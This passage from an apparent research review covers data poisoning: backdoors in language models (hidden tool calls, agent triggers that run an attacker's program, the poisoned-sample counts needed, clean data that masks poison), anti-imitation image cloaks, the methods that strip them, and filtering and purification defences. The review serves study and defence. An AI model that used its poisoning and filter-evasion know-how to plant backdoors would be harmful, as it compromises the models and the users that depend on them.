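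Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a theory for why backdoors resist dilution so well. They analysed a classifier simple enough to solve exactly and asked how strong a trigger must be when a fraction $\pi$ of one class is poisoned. If the classifier can only reweight features it already has, the required strength grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$. If it can learn new features, it learns to detect the trigger itself, and the required strength grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$. If the clean data grows 20-fold while the amount of poison stays the same, the trigger has to be about 4.5 times stronger in the first case and 2.1 times stronger in the second. The poisoned share still matters in this model, but a trigger that is already stronger than necessary might keep working as the share falls.

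### Clean data that helps the poisoner

In some fine-tuning experiments, adding clean data makes a backdoor work better. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The backdoor, a hidden tool call, never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, however few clean ones there were, and became common from about 1,000. The clean examples kept it hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered them, the model also misbehaved without the trigger, which made the backdoor easy to catch.

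Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a stronger version of this. They told a model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier work had shown that a model can pick up a trait from another copy of itself through unrelated data. A fresh copy fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. Another copy, fine-tuned on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones for other users, answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

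They got a similar result without using one model to teach another. They fine-tuned the same model on 600 requests from Michael for the name of a bird, each answered with a name that had gone out of use since the 1830s. The model then used a 19th-century persona in about 8% of its answers to Michael on other subjects. The figure rose to 72% when they added to the training data 20,000 requests from other users, answered with modern names.

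Their explanation is that poisoned examples alone don't show whether the odd behaviour goes with the task or with the name Michael, while clean examples of the same task show that it goes with the name. These clean examples don't count towards $c$ in the formula above, because they don't contradict the link between the trigger and the behaviour. A company that tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong, then mix the batch with clean data and get a working backdoor. The poisoner still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, and adding only unrelated clean data didn't produce the effect.

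### Where 250 documents aren't enough

"Near-constant" means that the number hardly changes as the clean data grows, but some backdoors need far fewer than 250 samples and others far more. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), about 23 poisoned examples reliably planted a backdoor when researchers fine-tuned a small add-on to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 15 or fewer were enough at 7 billion. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) describes triggers of increasing complexity, starting with a single token. At the tenth level, most runs failed even with 10,000 samples.

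Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant something more dangerous than gibberish. Their poisoned model works as an agent that types commands on a user's computer, and the trigger should make it download and run the attacker's program. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then put the models through three stages of clean training to turn them into agents. For each prompt they let the agent try 32 times, and counted a success if the malicious command appeared at least once. These are the success rates for a trigger made of rare characters:

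| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| 500,000 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The last row gives averages over three runs, and the others are single runs, so the details don't mean much. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did far better with 50,000 documents than with 500,000, which is probably luck, although it also read less clean text in that run. The largest model's three runs with 500,000 documents ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

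A more ordinary trigger worked much better. Hu and colleagues used file paths containing the word "anthropic", which can occur naturally on Anthropic's computers. The success rate for the largest model was 92.7% with 500,000 documents, but with 250 documents it was 0% for every model size.

Hu and colleagues tested a behaviour that is harder to learn than the one in the gibberish experiment and that has to survive a lot of clean training. Because they changed both things at once, their results don't show which matters more, but they do show that 250 documents isn't a safe estimate of what a serious attack would take. Half a million documents is only 0.1% of the training text, but 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed.

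It's also unclear whether larger models are easier to poison. In Hu and colleagues' main experiments, the backdoor survived better in larger models. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for their preference poison. After clean fine-tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters and under 15% in one with 709 million. The two teams used different poisons and different fine-tuning, and all their models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

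### Public poisoning campaigns

In January 2026 the organisers of a project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to hide links to poisoned data in their pages. Only programs that collect training data are likely to follow these links. The data is computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The organisers are anonymous and, according to one of them, work for major US AI companies. They state on their website that they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*).

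The study by Souly and colleagues inspired Poison Fountain, according to Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, a summary of a report in The Register. The summary wrongly describes the study as showing that a few malicious documents can degrade a model's quality, when the poisoned models in fact wrote normally unless someone used the trigger. Poison Fountain has no trigger, so its buggy code has to compete with all the working code in the training data. Nightshade's poisoned dog images similarly compete with real ones, but Poison Fountain doesn't target a single narrow concept as Nightshade does.

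For this kind of general damage, the share of poison matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models, one with poison and one without, and compared their perplexity on clean text:

$$\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}}{P_{\text{clean}}}-1\ \approx\ C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

$P$ is perplexity, $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the training text, and $C$ and $a$ are positive fitted numbers that depend on model size and training time. If the number of poisoned documents stays the same while the clean text grows tenfold, the damage shrinks by a factor of about $10^a$. The experiments used random poison, and carefully written bugs may do more harm per document. Still, to cause general damage, Poison Fountain would have to get more of its code into the training data as the dataset grows, and repeating the same kind of material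 could make that code easier to filter out.

No published measurement shows that Poison Fountain, Nightshade or a similar campaign has harmed a deployed model, and the number of sites that have joined Poison Fountain is unknown. Two incidents in which AI systems repeated false stories probably don't show such harm. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that posts false stories for AI companies to collect. DuckDuckGo's AI search summary once repeated a story that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes an account of a writer inventing a hot-dog-eating championship for tech journalists, which leading chatbots were repeating within 24 hours. That is too fast for a company to have trained a new model, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through live search. The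 DuckDuckGo summary may well have worked the same way.

The closest thing to real-world evidence comes from propaganda. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has published millions of articles that researchers believe are meant to influence language models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found material from the network in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and signs that language models had taken it in. These findings are evidence that deliberately planted text reaches training data, but they don't measure how much the text changed any model's answers.

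The lack of evidence means more for some attacks than for others. If Nightshade had turned dogs into cats in a popular image generator, users would have noticed. A general loss of quality from buggy code would be harder to trace, because a company would need a clean copy of the model for comparison. A working backdoor would leave no sign until someone used the trigger.

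## 2025 to 2026: trained detectors and general image editors remove cloaks

A company can check images for poison before training on them, but the filters that the Nightshade team tested in 2023 missed more than half of the poisoned images. At the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, Hanna Foerster and colleagues presented *LightShed*, a detector that caught 99.98% of Nightshade images in their tests and flagged no clean ones. It also removes the cloaks it finds.

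### How LightShed learns what a cloak looks like

LightShed works because anyone can download the cloaking tools. Someone who runs Nightshade on a clean picture has both versions of it, and the difference between them is the cloak. Foerster's team used such examples to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and builds an output from the compressed version. This one learns to return only the cloak, whereas most autoencoders learn to return the picture they receive.

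A clean picture has no cloak, so the output should be almost blank. To tell the two cases apart, the program calculates the output's Shannon entropy, which measures how varied its values are:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the output's values that equal $k$. If 99% of the values are 0 and the rest are 1, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. If the values are spread evenly over eight levels, it is 3 bits. When the entropy is above a threshold, the program flags the picture and subtracts the output from it:

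$$x_c-\hat\delta\;=\;x+(\delta-\hat\delta)$$

The cloaked picture is $x_c$, the original is $x$, the true cloak is $\delta$ and the network's estimate of it is $\hat\delta$. Subtracting a perfect estimate would restore the original, and any error in the estimate stays in the picture. Subtracting a good estimate keeps the artist's own pixels, which noisy upscaling doesn't.

Training on examples of cloaked pictures evidently helps a lot, since the Glaze team's 2023 detector had none to learn from and caught only about half of the cloaked pictures. *GLEAN* (2024) had already described a program that learned from Glaze's output how to remove the cloaks added by Glaze 2.1, the version meant to resist noisy upscaling.

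According to the LightShed website, Glaze and Nightshade had been downloaded a combined total of more than 8.8 million times. Foerster said in a University of Cambridge press release that artists needed to know they were "still at risk". The team shares its code only with researchers on request, which presumably keeps it from most imitators, but anyone with the skill to train a network can make their own training examples.

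One LightShed network can recognise cloaks from several tools, but a company facing a hostile poisoner may not be able to train such a detector. The poisoner can keep their program private, which leaves no examples of its output to learn from.

### Why cloaks have a pattern

A detector like this works only if cloaks on different pictures have something in common. In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma looked for common features in Glaze and Nightshade cloaks. They found that the cloaks have low entropy, meaning they are more regular than random noise, and closely follow the content of the picture.

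Part of their evidence comes from splitting each picture into waves of different widths and directions. A picture of a fence, for example, has strong waves running across the posts. Glaze and Nightshade add energy mostly in the directions where the picture's waves are already strong, whereas random noise would add a little in every direction. This probably helps to hide the cloak from people, since it sits among existing detail, but it also gives a network a regular pattern to learn.

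Martin and colleagues also examined the features that a detection network computes. Cloaked pictures still grouped by what they showed, with smaller groups inside for the type of protection. The detector can therefore recognise the content and the cloak separately, and a cloaked picture doesn't look like something else entirely to it. Using two tools on the same picture made the cloak easier to detect, which may work against artists who run both Glaze and Nightshade for extra protection.

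A designer could try to make cloaks less regular, but probably only to a point. A cloak has to push the encoder in a consistent direction to have much effect, and any perturbation budget used on random changes to confuse a detector isn't available for misleading the encoder. A hostile poisoner has the same problem, but can use a larger budget if nobody will look closely at the picture.

### Asking an image editor to remove the noise

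By 2026, imitators no longer needed a program designed to remove cloaks. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary image editors protected pictures and a short request to remove the noise. The editors were four open models (FLUX and three versions of Stable Diffusion) and the commercial image generator in GPT-4o. The researchers didn't train any of them on cloaks or adapt them to a particular cloaking tool.

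The open editors encode the picture as a latent, add noise to it, and then remove noise step by step, guided by the text request. The added noise hides the cloak, as in noisy upscaling. More noise removes more of the cloak but also changes more of the picture. OpenAI hasn't published how GPT-4o's generator works, so it's less clear why it also removes cloaks.

Pleimling and colleagues tested a style cloak, Mist, on 19 Van Gogh paintings. They cleaned the cloaked paintings, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on them and generated 1,000 pictures. CLIP then ranked 40 art styles by how well they matched each picture, and the researchers counted how often the right one, post-impressionism, came first or in the top three. The last column is BRISQUE, an automatic score for visible flaws (lower is better).

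| Training pictures | Right style first | Right style in top three | Flaws in generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloaked with Mist | 0.0% | 1.3% | 60.9 |
| Cleaned with INSIGHT | 0.7% | 48.2% | 29.2 |
| Cleaned with FLUX | 4.1% | 74.6% | 22.7 |

FLUX did much better than INSIGHT, the 2024 method that needs a photograph of each cloaked picture. But it's hard to tell how much of the style FLUX recovered, because Pleimling and colleagues didn't report a score for uncloaked paintings. The right style came first 4.1% of the time, barely above the 2.5% expected by chance, but was in the top three 74.6% of the time, far above the 7.5% expected by chance. CLIP may rank a neighbouring style above the right one for Van Gogh, in which case it would also rarely put the right style first for uncloaked paintings.

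The small sample is another problem. Pleimling and colleagues asked the INSIGHT team for more pictures, but the team couldn't provide any. INSIGHT also scored lower here than in its designers' own tests, where it reached roughly 83%, though those tests covered more painters and cloaks.

The cleaned paintings differed more from the originals than the cloaked ones did. On the 0-to-255 scale, the typical difference per pixel value was about 13 for the Mist paintings, 27 after FLUX and 32 after INSIGHT. These figures are converted from the paper's similarity scores. FLUX had replaced a small change that misleads the encoder with a larger one that mostly doesn't. So a company that wants to check whether a purification method works has to train a model on the cleaned images, because comparing their pixels with the originals won't show whether the cloak still works.

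### The cat pictures

Pleimling and colleagues also asked people to judge the results, but for this they used photos of cats instead of art. They put Mist cloaks on 100 pictures, cleaned them in several ways, and used textual inversion to teach a model a new word for the cats in each group of five. Fifteen people compared the generated cats with ones from a model that had learned from uncloaked pictures. Three people saw each pair, and the majority decided. These are the shares of pairs in which they found the cat from uncloaked pictures more realistic:

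| What the other model learned from | Uncloaked version more realistic |
|---|---|
| Cloaked pictures, cleaned with GPT-4o | 18% |
| Cloaked pictures, cleaned with FLUX | 30% |
| Cloaked pictures, not cleaned | 44% |
| Cloaked pictures, cleaned with noisy upscaling | 85% |
| Cloaked pictures, cleaned with LightShed | 90% |

The cats from GPT-4o's pictures were apparently better than those from the originals. In a second study, six other people chose the GPT-4o cats over those from LightShed and noisy upscaling in at least 87% of pairs on every question.

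This is weaker evidence about removing cloaks than it looks, because Mist had done little to protect the cat pictures. The model trained on the uncleaned pictures drew noisier cats, but people didn't find them significantly less realistic or less like cats. LightShed and noisy upscaling seem to have damaged the training pictures more than the cloak did. Pleimling and colleagues used pictures only 256 pixels square and had to change LightShed's output size from its usual 512, which may have made it less effective. Each row of the table is also based on only about 20 pairs.

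The results on cat images don't show whether GPT-4o preserves an artist's style. Redrawing a cat more neatly makes a better training picture, but doing the same to a rough ink sketch removes part of what the imitator wanted. Pleimling and colleagues tested only FLUX on art, and they used only the automatic measures.

Their results on faces suggest how fast editors are improving. UnGANable is a cloak that stops face-editing software from capturing a person's likeness. After the cloaked images were cleaned with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the software captured 63% of the faces, no more than after simple blurring. With the newer Stable Diffusion 3, it captured 78%. Size doesn't seem to explain the improvement, since Stable Diffusion 3 has 2 billion parameters and the older SDXL, which managed 64%, has 6.6 billion. Companies improve their editors for commercial reasons, so an imitator who waits gets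 better clean-up tools even if nobody works on removing cloaks.

### Cloaks that anticipate the clean-up

The obvious response is to search for a cloak that still works after the clean-up. Pleimling and colleagues tried this with UnGANable on 17 faces that their editor had already cleaned successfully, running the editor after every round of changes to the cloak. The search stalled after a few rounds, and cleaning still defeated the cloak on 14 of the 17 faces. They tried the same with SIREN, a hidden mark for tracing training pictures, and the search didn't produce a working mark.

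They conclude that resistant cloaks are hard to make. That may be true, but they made only two quick attempts, against an attack they had designed themselves, and neither involved a style cloak. They suggest that future designs use broad, gradual patterns instead of fine ones. Ordinary pictures are full of broad patterns, so an editor should be more likely to keep them.

Li, Zhang and colleagues had put more work into the problem with *StyleGuard*, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Part of their method is a new way to describe style. Glaze compares the encoder's features cell by cell, so a brushstroke in the top left corner of one picture counts as different from the same brushstroke in the bottom right of another. StyleGuard compares only the average of each feature over the whole picture and how much it varies:

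$$L_{\text{style}}=\|\mu_p-\mu_t\|^2+\|\sigma_p-\sigma_t\|^2-\|\mu_p-\mu_c\|^2-\|\sigma_p-\sigma_c\|^2$$

Here $\mu$ is the list of feature averages and $\sigma$ the list of variances, for the cloaked picture ($p$), a picture in a different style ($t$) and the clean original ($c$). Making this small moves the cloaked picture's style away from the original's and towards that of $t$. Cropping or resizing a picture moves its features around but has less effect on their averages, so the cloak should survive those changes better. The program uses several encoders at once, in the hope that the cloak will also work on others.

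StyleGuard's other new part deals with purification. A clean-up model removes noise from a picture by predicting it. StyleGuard adds a little noise to the cloaked picture, as an imitator would, and adjusts the cloak to make that prediction worse. Running the full clean-up in every round would take too much memory, so StyleGuard tests one randomly chosen step of it, using a model picked from a small set of upscalers and purifiers.

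Li and colleagues tested StyleGuard on 40 artists, with ten training pictures each, and on 100 celebrities. StyleGuard could change each pixel value by at most 8. They report that it protected pictures better than earlier cloaks against noisy upscaling and DiffPure, even with purifiers they hadn't used to compute the cloak. That's encouraging, but those purifiers may still be similar to the ones it was designed for, and an imitator can look for one that is very different.

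*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) presents another cloak designed to resist purification, but its advantage looks small. On a face dataset, generated pictures scored 0.55 for how closely they matched the real person, compared with 0.59 and 0.61 for two other cloaks. Lower scores mean better protection. Cloaks that aren't designed to resist purification do worse. *Fragile by Design* (2025) reports that DiffPure at its default strength defeated SimAC, a 2024 face cloak, with every prompt tested.

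### The June 2026 attack

Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization*, took a different approach to clean-up. Since a cloak works by giving a picture a misleading latent, they search for a better latent directly. The search minimizes

$$\|\mathcal{D}(z)-x_c\|^2+\lambda\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\|^2$$

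Here $z$ is the latent, $\mathcal{D}$ the decoder, $x_c$ the cloaked picture and $\lambda$ a weight. The first term makes the decoded picture look like the cloaked one, which to a person looks like the original. The second term is the generator's ordinary training loss, which cloaks tend to raise. On celebrity photos, Anti-DreamBooth raised it by about 25%. A second stage restores detail that the search blurred by keeping each pixel value close to the cloaked picture's.

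IMPRESS uses a similar idea without the second term, and it did much worse in these tests. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on five photos of each of 50 celebrities. The table gives the identity match (higher is better for the imitator) and the distance from the real photos, or FID (lower is better for the imitator). Without a cloak, the identity match was 0.47 and the FID was 172.

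| Cloak | Identity match, cloaked | Identity match, cleaned | Distance, cloaked | Distance, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 0.32 | 0.45 | 210 | 172 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.26 | 0.45 | 364 | 168 |
| AdvDM | 0.25 | 0.37 | 237 | 181 |
| SimAC | 0.28 | 0.45 | 307 | 170 |
| DisDiff | 0.43 | 0.47 | 175 | 166 |

The attack undid almost all of the protection from PhotoGuard, Anti-DreamBooth and SimAC, but only just over half of AdvDM's effect on identity. DisDiff had barely protected the faces before the attack. Just adding random noise also worked surprisingly well, reducing the distance for Anti-DreamBooth to 187, a better result than DiffPure or IMPRESS achieved.

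Xu and colleagues criticize people who design cloaks for testing them only against older attacks, but their own study covers only older cloaks, all five from 2024 or earlier. Neither they nor Pleimling and colleagues tested StyleGuard. The June attack should work on StyleGuard in principle, since StyleGuard also relies on misleading the encoder, but nobody trying to break StyleGuard has yet tested its designers' claims. Xu and colleagues also used only photos of faces, cats and sheep. A method that preserves a face well enough for a recognition program could still lose the texture of a painting.

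### Copying a style without any training

All these cloaks are designed for an imitator who trains something, even if it's only a new word. Many image editors can now copy the style of a reference picture without training on it, so cloaking against them is no longer data poisoning. The cloak has to fool an already trained model the one time it processes the picture, as attacks on classifiers did before cloaking.

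A cloak loses much of its advantage when a picture is used as a reference for an image editor instead of for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning uses each picture many times, but a reference picture affects only one request, and the user can try another editor if the result is poor. The artist also has to guess which encoder the editor uses, and commercial companies often keep theirs private.

The closest large test involved editing pictures rather than copying their style. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) ran 2,100 editing tasks on portraits, objects and animals with six kinds of cloak, including Mist, AdvDM and PhotoGuard. They first passed each cloaked picture through an editor with a different architecture from the one the cloak targeted, then edited the result as usual. The cleaned pictures produced edits closer to those the same requests produced from the uncloaked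 originals. Compared with edits of uncleaned pictures, the average squared difference in pixel values fell by half to three quarters, and FID fell by 50% to 70%.

Zhao and colleagues point out that image generators differ from classifiers when an attack fails to fool them. A classifier labels the adversarial picture correctly and leaves it unchanged, while an editor redraws the cloaked picture without the cloak. The new copy is then safe to use with any other model, including the one the cloak was made for. This can happen by accident when someone opens a cloaked picture in an ordinary editor for an unrelated reason and posts the result.

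Pleimling and colleagues' experiments suggest the same about reference pictures. An editor that can return a clean copy of a cloaked picture must recover roughly what the picture looks like, so it can presumably use the picture as a reference too. This inference is less certain for style than for content. A direct test would give several current editors a cloaked and an uncloaked reference from the same living artist and compare the results.

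A cloak can't help if the model can already imitate the style. When OpenAI added a new image mode to ChatGPT in March 2025, users filled social media with pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. They only had to name the style. OpenAI later blocked some requests for the styles of living artists, according to the LightShed website. Such a block works however the model learned the style, but it depends on the company's cooperation, and people who run open models can ignore it.

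### Whether a removable cloak still deters

A cloak might be worth using even if a determined person can remove it. The Nightshade team hopes to push companies into paying for licences, and a cloak can do that if avoiding the poison costs more than licensing the pictures. Toolmakers can also argue that a cloak succeeds when a company detects it and throws the picture out, because it has then worked as the "do not train" sign the artist wanted.

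How well the cost argument works depends on the imitator. Xu and colleagues' method takes about six minutes per picture on a gaming graphics card, so 20 pictures take two hours, on top of 15 minutes for fine-tuning. That may put off someone who is only curious, but not someone who plans to sell the results. General image editors are even easier to use, and Pleimling and colleagues spent only about $73 on GPT-4o for their entire study.

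At six minutes per picture, a company with five billion pictures would need 500 million hours of computing to clean them all, which is infeasible. With a good detector, it would only have to clean the pictures that were flagged. If 0.01% of the five billion have cloaks, that is 500,000 pictures and 50,000 hours, or about a week on 300 graphics cards. Discarding the flagged pictures would take even less computing and still leave the company with 99.99% of its data.

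So the "do not train" sign is most likely to work on large companies, which can easily do without any one artist's work. It is unlikely to stop an imitator, who wants that particular artist's pictures and has already decided to ignore the artist's wishes. Even a large company may be reluctant to discard pictures that are among the few good examples of a rare subject.

LightShed weakens both arguments. It detects a cloak by estimating it, so a company can clean a flagged picture by subtracting that estimate, which takes almost no extra computing, and keep the picture. A company that wants to respect artists' wishes can use the same detector to leave their pictures out, but it would probably have respected a plain written request too. A company that would ignore such a request can use the detector to find which pictures to clean.

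The pressure to pay for licences also weakens as detection improves. Nightshade threatens a company that collects pictures indiscriminately and can't tell which ones are poisoned. With a detector that misses 2 in 10,000, the company can keep collecting from everyone and deal only with the artists who used the tool. New versions of Nightshade could restore some of the threat until someone runs them on enough pictures to retrain the detector.

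## What the results mean for filtering, cleaning and robust training

A company that trains on pictures from the web, like an imitator who trains on cloaked art, wants a model that learns from the pictures and ignores whatever someone has added to them. Imitators have mostly solved this technical problem, but how much of their success a company can copy depends on how closely its situation matches theirs.

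| | Imitator | Company facing hostile poison | Who has it easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that poison is present | Often suspects it | Usually not | Imitator |
| Has the poisoner's tool | Yes, as a free download | Only if the poisoner used a public one | Imitator |
| Number of pictures | About 20 | 500 million to 5 billion | Depends on the defence |
| Can afford to lose data or quality | Very little | Some | Company |
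| Notices when a defence fails | Yes, by looking at the output | Not if the poison is a backdoor | Imitator |
| Poisoner can try again | Not with pictures already saved | Yes, whenever the company collects new data | Imitator |

The company's main advantages are that it can discard almost any single image and can tolerate slightly blurred brushstrokes. Its large dataset helps dilute the poison but rules out slow cleaning methods and checking images by eye.

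The other differences favour the imitator, and the most important is probably that imitators can see whether their last attempt succeeded. Trainers need to know this to benefit from moving second. A company that has trained a backdoored model sees normal behaviour, so it has no reason to try again. Pleimling and colleagues note that an artist has only one chance to protect a picture, but a hostile poisoner can post new images before each round of data collection and adapt them to any defence the company has made public.

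The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts defences by whether they act before, during or after training. A company can filter or clean its data before training, limit how much any one item influences the model during training, and try to repair the model afterwards.

### What filters catch

Shan and colleagues tested several filters against Nightshade, using 300 poison images per concept. They assumed the company knew how Nightshade worked and had the model the poisoner had used.

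One filter flagged images with unusually high training loss, since poison images are meant to contradict what a clean model has learned. It caught 47% of the 300 poison images, leaving 159, and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean images. The attack's success rate fell by less than 5%. The filter performed poorly because ordinary web data is messy, and many clean images also have a high loss.

Another filter used a model that scores how well a caption matches its picture. It caught 89% of the crude poison, such as a picture of a cat with a caption about a dog, but only 47% of the Nightshade images, again with 10% false positives. Nightshade's changes disrupt the image generator's encoder but mostly don't affect the caption-matching model. Shan and colleagues suggest this is because an encoder has to keep fine detail to redraw a picture, while caption matching depends on broader features.

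For the same reason, replacing all the captions with software-generated ones didn't help much, lowering the attack's success rate by less than 6%. The software recognized a dog in the poisoned picture and captioned it "dog", which is the caption the attack depends on.

A third filter computed how each image would change the model's parameters and looked for outliers. It caught less than 32% of the poison at the same false-positive rate. The researchers also considered watching for concepts that suddenly become more common. But between two random samples of 500,000 images from the same dataset, more than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30%. Adding 300 poison images changed the frequency of most concepts by less than that.

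### What a detection rate is worth

If a filter catches a share $d$ of the poison, and the attack needs $s$ images to get through, the poisoner has to place

$$N=\frac{s}{1-d}$$

Nightshade needs about 100 poisoned images when a company updates an existing model. If a filter detects 47% of them, the attacker has to place only 189 to get 100 through. At 99% detection the number rises to 10,000, and at the 99.98% that *LightShed* reached on Nightshade, it rises to 500,000. Buying expired domains could once have given an attacker control of about 40,000 images in a large web dataset. A 99% filter would let through 400 of those, more than the attack needs, while LightShed would let through 8. The difference between 99% and 99.98% could therefore decide whether the attack works.

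The formula also shows how much correct captions help a poisoner. The crude attack needs about 1,000 mislabelled pairs to get past the caption filter. Because the filter catches 89% of such pairs, the poisoner has to place about 9,100, nearly 50 times as many as with Nightshade, which uses correct captions.

All this assumes that the poisoner can't test images against the filter. A poisoner who has a copy of the filter can post only the images it misses. If the filter catches 99.98% of poisoned images, getting 100 past it means making 500,000, which would take 100 graphics cards less than a week at Nightshade's 94 seconds per image. Some images would get through only because their poison is weak, so the poisoner would probably have to make more than 500,000 to get 100 effective ones. But a poisoner who designs images to evade the filter should need far fewer attempts.

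Filters also discard clean images by mistake. A 10% false positive rate would remove 60 million of the 600 million images in LAION-Aesthetic. Filters are most likely to remove unusual images, which Shan and colleagues point out help a model with less common requests.

Checking the flagged images by hand isn't practical either. In the Nightshade tests, 73% of the images the loss filter flagged were poison, but the reported detection and false-positive rates imply that poison made up more than a third of the test set. With 300 poison images among 600 million, the same filter would flag 141 of them along with 60 million clean ones, so only about one in every 425,000 flagged images would be poison.

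LightShed flagged no clean images at all, but a test without errors only puts a limit on the error rate. If the true false-positive rate is $p$, the chance of testing $n$ clean images without a false alarm is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A perfect result on 1,000 clean images rules out false-positive rates above 0.3%, with 95% confidence. At 0.3%, the company would still lose 1.8 million of 600 million images. To be equally confident of losing fewer than 600, it would need a perfect result on 3 million clean images as varied as those on the web.

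### Poison from a private tool

*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* describes how LightShed suppresses a picture's content and amplifies structured patterns in the changes made to it. LightShed learned those patterns from public tools, so it may miss poison from a private program that produces different patterns.

The face-cloak detector trained only on LowKey's output caught 43.9% of Fawkes photos, which gives a rough idea of the loss. That rate is no better than the general filters' detection rate on Nightshade. By the formula above, 178 images would be enough for 100 to get through.

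A company could instead look for a side effect that any such poison is likely to have, such as the mismatch that IMPRESS measures between a picture and its decoded version. This requires no examples of the poison, only an encoder that the poison misleads, and IMPRESS found the mismatch hard to hide without weakening the cloak. Whether such a filter is usable depends largely on how many clean web pictures it would flag, which nobody seems to have established.

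### Cleaning hostile poison

A company that cleans every picture doesn't have to find the poisoned ones. Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PureGen*, tested this on poisons meant to plant errors in image classifiers. They trained a network to give each picture a score, called its energy, which is low for natural-looking pictures. Poisoned pictures scored higher than clean ones. Their program then changes each picture in small steps:

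$$x_{\tau+\Delta\tau}=x_\tau-\Delta\tau\,\nabla G(x_\tau)+\sqrt{2\Delta\tau}\;\varepsilon_\tau$$

Here $x_\tau$ is the picture at time $\tau$, $\Delta\tau$ is the step size, $G$ is the energy, $\nabla G$ is the direction in which $G$ rises fastest, and $\varepsilon_\tau$ is fresh random noise. The middle term makes the picture look more natural, and the last disturbs faint patterns. After about 150 steps, the processed picture was closer to the clean original than to the poisoned version it started from. Another version, which adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model, took about 75 steps.

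Some of the same researchers later tried to do it in one step. Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025), in *PUREVQ-GAN*, encode a picture 32 pixels square as an 8-by-8 grid, replace the features in each cell with the nearest of 512 learned patterns, and redraw the picture from those. Choosing one of 512 patterns takes 9 bits, so the whole picture has to fit into 576 bits, or 72 bytes, compared with 3,072 bytes for the original pixels. That leaves little room for a faint poison. (They also report that the redrawn pictures are almost identical to the originals, which is surprising for a 72-byte description.)

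They compared both approaches with plain JPEG compression on CIFAR-10, poisoning 1% of the training pictures. Gradient Matching and Bullseye Polytope try to make the classifier misclassify one chosen picture, and Narcissus plants a backdoor with a faint trigger. Each entry gives the attack's success rate, then the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures.

| Cleaning method | Gradient Matching | Narcissus | Bullseye Polytope |
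|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% / 94.8% | 44.0% / 94.9% | 46% / 89.8% |
| JPEG | 0% / 90.0% | 1.8% / 92.9% | 0% / 90.4% |
| PureGen, energy version | 1% / 93.0% | 1.4% / 92.9% | 0% / 87.5% |
| PureGen, diffusion version | 0% / 90.9% | 1.6% / 91.0% | 0% / 91.5% |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0% / 92.8% | 1.6% / 94.6% | 0% / 91.4% |

JPEG compression did almost as well as the specialised programs at stopping the attacks. Its main disadvantage was that the classifier was one to three points less accurate than with PureVQ-GAN. This fits the earlier results on unlearnable examples, where JPEG also undid most of the damage. Image generators may be harder to protect, since they are more sensitive to leftover poison.

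If Branch and colleagues ran as many trials as Bhat and colleagues, who ran 100 of Gradient Matching and 50 of Bullseye Polytope, the true success rates could be as high as 3% and 6% rather than zero. Branch and colleagues also clean the pictures that the finished classifier receives. With Narcissus, this could remove the trigger before it takes effect, so the result doesn't show that cleaning the training data kept the backdoor out of the model. A company that cleans its training data but releases the model can't make users clean their inputs.

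A bigger problem is that the poisoners in these tests weren't trying to get past the cleaning. Branch and colleagues write that attackers "cannot bypass" the 72-byte description, but they don't report an attack designed to bypass it. Such an attack would search for changes that push a cell's features from one learned pattern to another, because those changes would survive the cleaning. The limits on visible change were also tight, typically 8 or 16 per pixel value. A hostile poisoner can exceed them if nobody will look at the picture.

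### What cleaning leaves behind

Purification removes faint patterns and keeps what a person can see. This is enough for poison like Nightshade's, where the visible picture and its caption are both correct, so a poisoned picture of a dog becomes useful training data once the pattern is gone.

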